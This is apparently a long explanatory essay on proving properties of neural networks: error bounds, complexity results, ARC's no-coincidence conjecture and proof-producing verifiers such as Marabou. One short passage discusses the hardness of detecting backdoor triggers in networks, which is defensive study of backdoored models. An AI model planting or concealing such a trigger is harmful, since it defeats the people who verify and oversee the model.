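The same factor can apply at every layer. Suppose a network has 1,024 units per layer and every weight is 1/32 or −1/32 at random. If each unit has an error of about 1, each unit in the next layer typically also has an error of about √1,024/32 = 1. In the worst case, the error is 1,024/32 = 32. A checker that bounds one layer at a time therefore multiplies its bound by 32 at each layer and reaches 1,048,576 after four layers, while the real error is still about 1.

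The true worst case grows more slowly, because errors that line up with one unit's weights are effectively random relative to most other units' weights. A checker can take advantage of this by treating a layer's errors as a single vector and bounding its length. A matrix stretches a vector by at most its largest singular value, which is about 2 for a random matrix like this one, so four layers stretch the error at most 16 times. Adding ReLUs doesn't weaken this bound, since a ReLU never moves two values further apart. The whole error could still fall on one unit, so the bound on any single unit's error is 32 × 16 = 512.

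Confirming the largest singular value takes around a billion operations per layer, or a thousand per weight. A quicker check uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, as an upper bound. Computing it means reading each weight only once, but here it gives 32 again. Gross and colleagues knew of no tighter bound that a checker can always confirm faster than a full decomposition.

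### Four matrices that look like noise

The four-number network shows the same growth with trained weights. Its attention table is a product of four matrices, and across the 151 networks the table's largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next about 13. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the largest components from each of the four matrices and multiplied what remained. Entries in the same row of this leftover table differ by at most 1.85. In the same units, an entry in the full table rises by about 7 when the number attended to is one higher, so the leftover differences are too small to change which number gets the most attention.

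The table shows what a checker can prove about that difference with less and less multiplication. The last column divides each limit by 7.

| What the checker computes | Limit on the difference | Equivalent gap between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole product | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Part of the product, with a row-by-row bound on the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
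| Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Row-by-row bound applied to one matrix after another | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 97, the proof must allow for noise cancelling the advantage of a number 14 higher. If it would otherwise need a gap of 4 between the largest number and the rest, it now needs about 18, and only 29% of sequences have a gap that wide. This rough estimate is close to the 32% that Gross and colleagues proved on average without multiplying out the attention matrices. With the Frobenius norms, the required gap is wider than the whole range from 0 to 63, so only the 64 sequences that repeat a single number could pass. Gross and colleagues call the result of bounding the matrices separately trivial, which is true of the crudest bound, but the row-by-row version still proves something, though the result is poor.

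Nobody knows why the four leftover errors combine so harmlessly, and the only known way to show that they do is to multiply them. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up.

### Why multiplying first stops working

Filan asked what was wrong with simply multiplying the matrices, and Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even for large networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of length 4,096, the product takes about 10¹³ multiplications. That is far more than the number of weights in the matrices, but about as many as a ten-billion-weight model performs to process a thousand tokens.

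Multiplying the matrices helps because the product shows which errors cancel. Suppose a small error reaches two units, as e in one and −e in the other, and the next layer adds the units. The product has a zero for this path, whatever e is. If each unit applies a ReLU, whether the errors cancel depends on what else the units receive. When both also receive a signal of 10, both stay positive and the errors still cancel. When they receive nothing else, the negative one becomes zero and the sum is |e|. No single matrix then works for every input, so the checker has to go back to splitting the inputs by which units are active.

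### Proving that nothing interferes

An account of how a network gets its answers only has to describe the process, while a proof also has to rule out anything that could interfere with it. Gross, speaking to Filan, compared this to explaining how a person grows. A complete argument would have to describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, and some poisons kill in tiny doses.

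The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on the four-number network, gives an example from image recognition in *Formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise*. Researchers had found a neuron that detects curves and feeds a later curve detector. To guarantee what the later neuron does, they would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that none does unless somebody finds one. Because a proof can't rest on this assumption, ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

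Noise can also come from parts of the network that do useful work elsewhere. Random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, which lets a network represent more features than its vectors have entries. Each feature then overlaps slightly with the others. For 10,000 random vectors of length 1 with 1,024 entries each, a typical overlap is about 1/32, or 0.03, and even the largest is probably below 0.2. Confirming these overlaps directly means comparing 50 million pairs, which takes about 5,000 multiplications per number in the vectors. Faster methods of matrix multiplication reduce the arithmetic but still compute every overlap. Gross told Filan that a check that takes less computation for randomly chosen vectors would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

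Even after all those comparisons, the limit can be loose. If 100 features are active at once, the overlaps with any one of them typically add up to about 0.3. A proof that establishes only that each overlap is below 0.2 has to allow for a total of almost 20.

### How large the margin must be

As in the permutation proofs, whether errors of this size matter depends on the margin M that the right answer would have if the explanation were exact. A proof can count a group of inputs as correct only if

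M > a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

where eᵢ is the proved limit on one error and aᵢ is the most that the rest of the network could amplify it before it reaches the scores. A useful model-sized proof needs this to hold for most inputs, using limits that a checker can compute with only a modest number of operations per weight.

Suppose the margin is 7 and each of four layers adds an error of 0.001. If every later layer can amplify an error 32 times, the sum is

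0.001 × (1 + 32 + 1,024 + 32,768) ≈ 33.8,

and the proof fails. If every layer can at most double an error, the sum is only 0.015. A network can fail this test and still be right on every input, because the errors may never combine in the worst way.

### Training and rebuilding networks for proof

In the slide deck *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross suggests reducing the noise during training by adding parts of the proof to the training objective, so that training also reduces the error terms. Where the noise does nothing, this should do little harm to the network's performance. Gross told Filan he thought the four-number network would even become more accurate if its attention table were exactly one column times one row. But training can't simply set noise to zero if the same weights do something important elsewhere.

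Certified training already puts a worst-case bound into the objective, usually for small changes to the training inputs. *Veriphi* (2026) uses the objective

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

and raises κ from 0 to 0.5 during training. The worst-case loss comes from interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values for each unit through the network. These are the crude limits that grew 32-fold per layer in the random example, but training can favour weights for which the ranges stay narrow.

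Adding a penalty to the auxiliary network is easier because it leaves the original model unchanged. The crosscoder penalty in *Interactions between crosscoder features* had this effect, but not enough to give a useful bound on the whole model. At one penalty strength, removing the largest feature at each neuron lowered the share of performance recovered by 0.38, while removing the second-largest lowered it by only 0.01.

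In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the model itself, starting from a design the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He replaced softmax with sparsemax, which gives weak tokens exactly zero attention instead of a small amount, and used a simpler nonlinearity made of two straight segments. After training, he removed all 25 layer normalisations, which raised the loss on web text by only 0.0087. Together, the changes raised the loss from 3.134 to 3.206.

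Small circuits taken from the trained model came close to the right behaviour but kept failing on new examples. Somani got an exact circuit for choosing the right closing bracket only by keeping all 144 attention heads. For closing quotation marks, he replaced the relevant attention with a short program, froze the rest of the model and retrained only the program's connections to it. Freezing the rest mattered because in earlier experiments with a model of about 8,000 weights, ordinary retraining had restored the behaviour without using the program.

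The rebuilt circuit chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the full set of checks took 67 seconds. Somani also proved that its choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01. For right answer y and wrong answer t, this requires

margin > 0.01 × Σₖ |U[k, y] − U[k, t]|,

where U is the output matrix. The absolute values mean that every change works against the right answer. Random changes of the same size would typically do much less harm, because they would partly cancel. The least robust prompt could tolerate changes of about 0.015.

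This is a strong result for a network of that size, but it avoids much of the noise problem. The proof covers the circuit with the contributions of the rest of the model set to zero, so it doesn't bound their effect. The verifier also checks the prompts one at a time, so it doesn't reduce the number of inputs to check. Somani makes no claim about the unmodified model, and a counterexample outside the list shows the result doesn't extend to every prompt.

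Stricter designs leave less noise but can be harder to train. Transformer Programs are transformers restricted so that researchers can convert what they learn into readable Python code. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) finds that accuracy can fall as training moves from soft choices to the discrete ones that code needs. The readable code can also be wrong, as when one program fails on an input of seven 4s even though training allowed both that symbol and that length. The paper checks correctness only on small sets of inputs because verification takes so much computation.

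Writing the weights directly can avoid the noise altogether. In a further test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, fresh sessions of the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 new specifications. Of the first submissions, 25 were certified as exact, and the other five, which compute taxes, were within 11 cents at every whole-dollar income. The method works only for tasks that someone can specify completely, which rules out most of what people train networks to do.

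### Ordered vectors, longer checks and weaker guarantees

For noise that comes from useful features, Gross suggested replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. For vectors with 1,024 entries, one such arrangement combines the 1,024 coordinate directions with 1,024 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32. Any two of these 2,048 vectors overlap by either 0 or 1/32. A checker can confirm that the vectors follow the pattern without comparing pairs, and the allowance for 100 active features falls from almost 20 to about 3. But this arrangement holds far fewer features than the 10,000 random vectors, and the network would have to learn to use it. Gross offered the idea to Filan as a direction for research and had not tried it on a trained network.

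We can spend more computation on the noisy part without changing the network. In the four-number proofs, multiplying out part of the attention product more than doubles the average proved accuracy and takes roughly twice as many operations. This is the best-tested remedy, but it works only if the matrices have no nonlinearity between them.

Filan proposed a probabilistic guarantee, which would come from computing a random sample of entries from the leftover product and checking that they are small. This could show that large entries are very likely rare, but not that there are none. Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out how to combine samples from paths that share the same matrices. ARC gives up more certainty by assuming that noise has no structure until someone points some out. According to *Formal verification heuristic explanations and surprise*, ARC's estimates for the four-number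 network are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds, but discovering new structure could overturn them.

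## Whether every small network has a short proof of what it does

Nobody has proved a useful bound for a large trained network. There may be a proof that nobody has found, or there may be none short enough to check. Complexity theory bears on the second possibility. Complexity theorists call a proof short if the number of steps needed to check it is polynomial in the size of the network, meaning at most some fixed power of it, such as the square or the cube. Like the proof lengths given so far, this count leaves out the work of finding the proof. Model-sized proofs have to meet a stricter limit, so where no short proof exists, no model-sized proof does either.

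### Proving a failure and proving there is none

One failing input is a short proof that a network fails. The question "Does this network fail on any input?" is therefore in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof. The opposite question, "Is this network right on every input?", is in coNP, the class for which every "no" has a short proof. A "yes" to this second question has no obvious proof shorter than running every input.

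### A formula written as a network

To see why short proofs might not exist, it helps to turn a logical formula into a network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses this example:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit per clause can then detect whether the clause is false:

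| Clause | Unit | Inputs that make it 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ or X₂ or X₃ | relu(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 0 |
| not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃ | relu(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) | x₁ = x₃ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
| not X₂ or X₃ or X₄ | relu(x₂ − x₃ − x₄) | x₂ = 1, x₃ = x₄ = 0 |

The unit is 0 on all other inputs of zeros and ones. The network outputs 3 minus the sum of the units, so its output is the number of true clauses. On the input 0, 1, 1, 0, every unit is 0 and the output is 3. Ten of the 16 possible inputs give 3, and the other six give 2.

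If an output of 3 counts as a failure, this network fails, and any of the ten inputs proves it. An unsatisfiable formula gives a network that never fails. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example with eight clauses, one for each choice of which of three variables to negate. Every assignment of values makes exactly one clause false, so a network that counts true clauses always outputs 7, never the 8 that would count as a failure.

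Eight inputs are easy to check one by one. A formula with 300 variables and 1,300 clauses has about 10⁹⁰ inputs, but its network needs only about 6,500 weights, fewer than the four-number network has.

The translation takes almost no work, so if every network that never fails had a short proof of this, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof too. Unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, meaning that every problem in coNP translates into it, so all of coNP would then lie in NP and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, every network that never fails has a short proof of this. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ. If they do, then in every proof system, some networks that are right on every input have no short proof of it.

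The difficulty remains when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) builds a slightly larger network, with 4n + 2m + 1 units for n variables and m clauses. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers this network's output, so if any real-valued input makes it fail, some input of zeros and ones does too.

### How little it takes to make a network hard

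Katz and colleagues proved the original result in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verification program Reluplex. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), they too started from formulas with three terms per clause. Researchers usually call verification NP-complete because they pose it as a search for a failing input. Proving that no such input exists is the coNP side of the same problem.

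Verification is hard because of the nonlinear units. Bollig shows that if every unit is linear, linear programming finds a failing input or rules one out in polynomial time. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with at most four units per layer.

They also consider running one such network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, and ask whether any starting point in a given region leads to a forbidden point within a set number of steps. If that number is no larger than the size of the problem, this is again NP-complete. If it can be exponentially larger, say 10³⁰ steps written as a 31-digit number, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP. A starting point that fails is then not a short proof of failure, because checking it may take 10³⁰ steps.

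If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable. For any fixed proof system, some of these networks never reach the forbidden region but have no proof, however long, that they don't. Otherwise a computer could settle every case by searching for a failing run and a proof at the same time. The shortest-path and gene-finding networks had short proofs covering inputs of every size, but those proofs relied on what the repeated rule did, and no method can produce such a proof for every repeated rule.

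The formula construction also works in a transformer with a multi-layer perceptron. The transformer has one attention head per input position, and each head copies its token to the last position, where the perceptron computes the clause units. Softmax makes the copies slightly inexact, but the output for a satisfied formula is at least 1 higher than any other, so the errors don't hide whether the formula is satisfied. The four-number network has no perceptron, so this construction doesn't apply to it.

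A network can be hard to verify even if its weights aren't finely tuned. Soltanalian adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ to every weight of networks that encode logical formulas. In each formula, either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth of them are false under any assignment. With 64 or more clauses, the noise has less than a 0.04% chance of changing whether the network ever fails. Soltanalian uses this to show that, under a standard assumption, no verifier can be both always right and fast on average over the noise.

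Some safety claims are even harder. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that forces a certain output whatever the rest of the input is. Naming the trigger doesn't prove a backdoor exists, because someone still has to show that the trigger works on every input. Wurm proves that detecting triggers made from a fixed set of values is complete for the class one level above NP and coNP.

### Counting the failures

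The exact accuracy of a network depends on how many inputs fail. If an output of 3 counts as failure, the three-clause network has an accuracy of 6/16, or 37.5%. For any encoded formula, we can use the exact accuracy to calculate how many ways there are to satisfy it. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P and are at least as hard as anything in NP or coNP, because an exact count also shows whether there are any solutions. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, an exact counter could answer the backdoor question too. Finding the exact set of inputs that produce a given output is #P-hard, so Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) look for approximate descriptions of that set in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*.

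A proof of accuracy is usually still useful if the figure it proves is slightly below the true accuracy, and allowing this changes the answer. The twenty-number network has 8,832 weights of 32 bits, so there are at most about 2^283,000 networks of its design. For a list of a billion random sequences, the chance that a given network's accuracy on the list is more than one percentage point above its true accuracy is at most e^(−200,000), or about 2^(−288,500). Summed over all the networks, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is below 2^(−5,000). So for almost every such list, no network of this design has an accuracy on the list more than one percentage point above its true accuracy.

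A checker with a good list built in could run the network on it, subtract one point and never accept a false claim. That takes a billion forward passes instead of 10³⁶. This doesn't contradict the limit on checkers that can only see a network's outputs, because that limit assumes an opponent can choose any function, and here the opponent can choose only small networks. But nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that a particular list is good, so although the short proofs exist, we can't be certain which ones they are. The list also can't prove that a network never fails, because it would almost certainly miss a single failing input.

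### What the proofs of 2026 settled

AI systems resolved several related questions in 2026. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving three-term formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. When the algorithm runs on an unsatisfiable formula, the record of its steps is a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The result therefore also lowers the known upper limit on the length such proofs need, though the limit is still far above any fixed power of n.

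On 24 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, less than four hours apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means that certain polynomials can't be computed by a short sequence of additions and multiplications. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that a computer can't answer in polynomial time every question whose answer it can check in polynomial time. The theorem makes it more plausible that exact counting is hard, but it doesn't apply to computers that can do more than add and multiply. The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade, cited in 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), thinks P versus NP still needs new methods.

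A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also settle P versus NP. If P and NP were equal, a computer could answer every question in NP quickly, and it could answer the opposite question just as quickly by swapping "yes" and "no", so NP would equal coNP. According to the abstract of Anthropic's paper, P versus NP remains unresolved. A few days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported rumours of unpublished breakthroughs, but rumours don't settle the question. It is still unknown whether every network that never fails has a short proof that it never fails.

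### Hard formulas and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst networks of a given size. Every network that anyone has trained could still have a short proof, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. An unsatisfiable formula may be unsatisfiable for no reason beyond the fact that every assignment fails. But a trained network performs well because training adjusted its weights until it did, so something in the weights probably accounts for the performance.

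This argument is stronger for average performance than for the claim that no input fails. Training rewards a good score on the training data, which explains why a network is usually right on similar inputs. But that gives no particular reason why the network would be right on all 10³⁶ inputs, most of which it has never received.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to make precise an informal principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that outrageous coincidences in mathematics don't happen without a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, for example, we would expect an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

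The formal version uses reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let Z(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

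1. whenever Z(C) is true, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
2. for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

When n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input like a random permutation, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. The chance of none is about e^(−1,048,576), or one in 10^455,000. Some circuits have no such cases for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

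V's task is easier than a proof checker's because V may accept some circuits for which Z is false. Suppose a circuit leaves its first 20 bits alone and scrambles the other 40. By the same calculation, the expected number of bad cases is now one, so there is about a 37% chance of none. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have no bad cases, and it may accept the others too, because circuits with this structure are rare.

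If V had to reject every circuit for which Z is false, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. To see why, suppose D is any circuit with n input bits and one output bit. We can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that leaves z unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Z is true of the new circuit exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote reverses this condition, but the argument works once it is corrected.) ARC's researchers believe that NP ≠ coNP, so their conjecture depends on requiring V to reject only 99% of random circuits, rather than every circuit for which Z is false.

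ARC chose this property after simpler ones failed. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could recognise most of those without advice by trying a few random inputs. When n is large, violations of Z are too rare to find that way. ARC also suspects that the advice only needs to be slightly longer than the circuit, which would make it about the size of the model.

### Objections to the conjecture

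An ARC researcher acknowledged in the comments on *a computational no coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter there argued against it using Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that some true statements with short proofs in a stronger system have only astronomically long ones in a weaker system. The commenter thought heuristic reasons wouldn't help, because any system for writing them down would have similar gaps. The commenter also thought that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. For example, running a program may be the shortest way to explain why it stops after exactly 100 steps.

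Jacob Hilton replied that a coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely to have happened by chance, given how many chances it had. Among 1,024 possibilities that each have a 1% chance, about ten will occur without any reason. For n = 20, there are at most about 2^231,000 random circuits of the kind ARC describes, and each would have about a 2^(−1,513,000) chance of satisfying Z, so none of them should satisfy Z by luck alone.

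This is a good answer to the example of the program that stops after 100 steps. It shows that a circuit satisfying Z must be unusual, but not that short advice can express what is unusual about it or that a fast checker could recognise it. There is little evidence about that. Eric Neyman, who works at ARC, reported that small circuits chosen at random from those with the property have very obvious structure, but nobody knows whether large ones do too.

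The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, but that may not matter much. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given one further assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out a circuit that satisfies Z by chance.

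Random circuits may also be a poor model of neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a network with random weights behaves like a random function. As depth and width grow, its outputs on different inputs become nearly independent only if its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed values. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only if it is shifted down by about 0.4. With ordinary ReLUs, the outputs on different inputs grow more alike with depth. For networks that meet the condition, they propose a new version of Z, in which no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

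The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* has since stated a principle that applies directly to neural networks. Under this principle, every setting of a network's weights has an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights. An algorithm could use this explanation to estimate the network's average output by reasoning from the network's structure, as accurately as random sampling would in the same time. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, the full version of the principle requires good estimates for randomly chosen variants of the question.

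Such an estimate would have no proved bound, but like a proof, it would not extrapolate from unexplained successes. If the network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs and nothing in the explanation accounts for it, the algorithm should estimate an average of 100/2ⁿ, as a partial enumeration would. ARC has not proved the principle, which in this form guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it.

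## The cost of finding a proof and the cost of checking it

The length of a proof doesn't include the work of finding it. A proof can contain a complicated string, such as a list of gaps or feature strengths, and Gross told Filan that nobody has to count how hard the string was to find. The uncounted work includes the time people spend studying a network, any automated search, and the training of auxiliary networks such as crosscoders. For crosscoder proofs, it also includes the enumeration that the proof is meant to replace. Gross thought random sampling could reduce the computation in that step, but the result would then be only probabilistic.

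### When the search matters

Suppose finding a proof takes F operations, checking it takes C, and running every input takes E. If n people each want to confirm the claim and don't trust one another, sharing a proof takes F + nC operations in total, while running every input separately takes nE. As n grows, F becomes a negligible part of the first total.

A single user has to both find the proof and check it, which takes F + C. For the four-number network, the search for the best gaps alone takes longer than running every input, so a single user saves time by skipping the proof. If the search took an hour, each check took a second, and running every input took a minute, the proof would start to save time overall with the 62nd checker.

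We can also fairly ignore the work of finding a proof when someone with a lot of computing power has to convince someone with little, as when a developer makes a claim to a regulator. The same applies when we use proof length to measure understanding. Gross mentioned OpenAI's early work in which one language model labelled the neurons of another. It is hard to tell how far to trust such labels. If the system produced a proof instead, people could grade it by the proof's length and the tightness of its bound, however long the search took.

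When there are too many inputs to run, the computation spent finding a proof matters too. A proof about the twenty-number network would be useless if finding it took 10³⁶ forward passes. Gross and colleagues avoided such a search because the argument they worked out from one four-number network also held for the other 150 and for longer inputs.

### People, crosscoders and AI systems

Gross starts a hand-written proof by choosing its length. He might allow the number of operations to grow with the cube of the vocabulary size, which limits how many cases he can distinguish. He then goes through the network part by part and keeps as much of the variation as the limit allows. With a cubic limit, each case could be a combination of the last token, the largest token and either the largest of the other tokens or the answer under consideration. Writing such a proof takes skilled work for every new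 kind of task, and the first explanation may be wrong, as it was for 45 of the 100 permutation networks.

Training a crosscoder automates much of the study and works for ordinary language models, but so far the resulting bounds on whole models are vacuous.

AI systems could take over the human part. They have already found proofs of hard theorems, including the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. Mistakes during the search don't matter if the final check is sound, so the system that finds the proof doesn't have to be reliable. But someone also has to check the written argument that the bound is valid for any weights. Gross's team wrote that argument with pen and paper. He told Filan that it could be entered into a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, so that nobody would have to trust the author. The language model used by Bhattacharjee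 and colleagues had an easier task, because it wrote networks that were simple to certify instead of explaining trained weights.

### Verifiers that leave a record

Automated verifiers need no explanation of the network. They usually check claims that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the verifier Marabou that also outputs a proof.

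Marabou first ignores the ReLUs and uses linear programming to look for values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits. If the values it finds break the rule for some ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Marabou repeats this within each case, which produces a tree. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no bad input exists.

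The proof consists of this tree and a list of multipliers for each branch. By a result called Farkas's lemma, whenever linear constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of the equations makes the contradiction obvious. In a toy network from the paper, the output is y = f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ are ReLU outputs, and the claim is that y is never −1 or less. The equation can be written as

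y − f₂ − 2f₃ = 0.

If y is at most −1 and the other two values can't be negative, the left side is at most −1, so it can't be 0. This example needs only one equation. In a real network, finding the multipliers takes a search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

A separate check is useful because verifiers are complicated programs that can contain bugs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers on code that implements neural networks and found that they returned nearly all their wrong verdicts within the first few seconds.

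Isac and colleagues also made the proofs smaller. Marabou derives many intermediate limits on individual neurons, and each needs its own list of multipliers. Their method traces which of these limits the final contradictions use and deletes the rest. It then drops limits that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, if a weighted sum comes to −2 and any value below 0 is a contradiction, the proof can drop a limit that contributed only −1.

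The table gives averages for four of the six benchmarks, before and after this trimming. The times for finding a proof include queries for which Marabou found a bad input.

| Networks | Lists of multipliers | Time to find | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 s → 295 s | 66 s → 7.8 s |
| Control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 s → 93 s | 13.8 s → 2.6 s |
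| Handwritten digits | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 s → 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 s → 0.58 s | 0.32 s → 0.11 s |

For the digit classifier, checking the untrimmed proofs took longer on average than finding them, so a user who trusted Marabou would have saved time by running it again instead of checking its proofs. After trimming, checking is between 5 and 38 times as fast as finding.

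These proofs are still larger than the networks themselves. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, and even a trimmed proof has about four lists of multipliers per weight. Without trimming, 57 of the 180 collision-avoidance queries ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. The simplest form of trimming eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved claims from 82 to 107, though 29 queries then ran out of time. Each digit proof also covers only small changes to one image and one possible wrong answer, so ruling out every wrong answer for that image takes nine proofs.

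In the worst case, every neuron needs a split and the tree has 2³⁰⁰ branches. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shrinking the network by merging neurons with similar ranges. One part of the proof would show that the smaller network never gives a forbidden output, and another would show that its range of possible outputs always contains the original network's output. They expect this to shorten proofs but haven't measured whether it does.

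### Checking with random questions

A checker can do much less work if we allow it a tiny probability of accepting a false claim. The result is then a certificate but not strictly a proof, although computer scientists call many of these methods interactive proofs.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Wang, 2025) describes a simple example, Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1977 test for checking matrix multiplication. Suppose someone claims that the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the two vectors will almost certainly differ. The test takes about 3n² multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes n³.

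This would help with the copying table of the four-number network. A checker could test a claimed table with about 10,000 multiplications, while computing the last matrix product alone takes 131,072. But someone still has to compute the table, and the checker has to read all of it, so the number of steps would grow with the square of the vocabulary size.

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1990, goes much further. It lets a checker confirm the sum of a polynomial over all 2ⁿ combinations of n zeros and ones without adding up the values. For example, P(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 if x or y is 1, and 0 if both are 0. If P = 1 means that a network fails on an input, the sum of P over all four inputs is the number of failures. The prover and the checker both do arithmetic modulo 101, so every number is between 0 and 100.

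1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The prover adds up P over y only, leaving x open, and sends the result, s₁(x) = x + 1. The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5, and computes s₁(5) = 6. The prover now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = 6.
4. The prover sends s₂(y) = P(5, y) = 5 − 4y. The checker confirms that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
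5. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7, and computes s₂(7) = −23, which is 78 modulo 101. It then computes P(5, 7) directly and also gets 78, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 4. The line x + 1 would fail the check in step 2, so the prover would have to send a different line, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so there is at most one chance in 101 that the checker picks that point. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The total chance that the checker accepts the false sum is at most 2 in 101, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

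With n variables, the checker performs n of these small checks and evaluates the polynomial once. If the sum is 0, the network never fails. This method uses interaction and allows a small chance of error, so it works whether or not NP equals coNP.

The prover has no such shortcut. Wang points out that its work is exponential in the number of variables. For 120 bits of input, it has to add up the polynomial over 2¹¹⁹ combinations of the other variables just to send the first line. Nobody could therefore produce the certificate for the twenty-number network, even though it would be short.

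### Many evaluations for little more than the price of one

In 2016, Ryan Williams found a way to check many evaluations with a single message from the prover. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, considers an arithmetic circuit, which uses only addition and multiplication over a finite set of numbers. The circuit has n inputs, s gates and degree d, meaning that its output is a polynomial in which no term multiplies more than d inputs together. Evaluating it at K points directly takes about s × K operations. A checker can confirm all K answers in about

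s + K × max(n, d)

operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, with any chosen limit on the chance of error.

The method puts all K points on one curve and labels each with a number. The checker builds n polynomials that turn a label into the coordinates of its point. Substituting these polynomials into the circuit gives a one-variable polynomial R of degree at most about dK. The prover sends a polynomial Q and claims it equals R. The checker picks a random number r, runs the circuit once on the coordinates for r, and compares the result with Q(r). If Q is wrong, Q and R agree at no more than about dK values of r, a tiny share of the numbers available. If the results match, the checker gets all K answers by evaluating Q at the labels, which a fast algorithm can do together.

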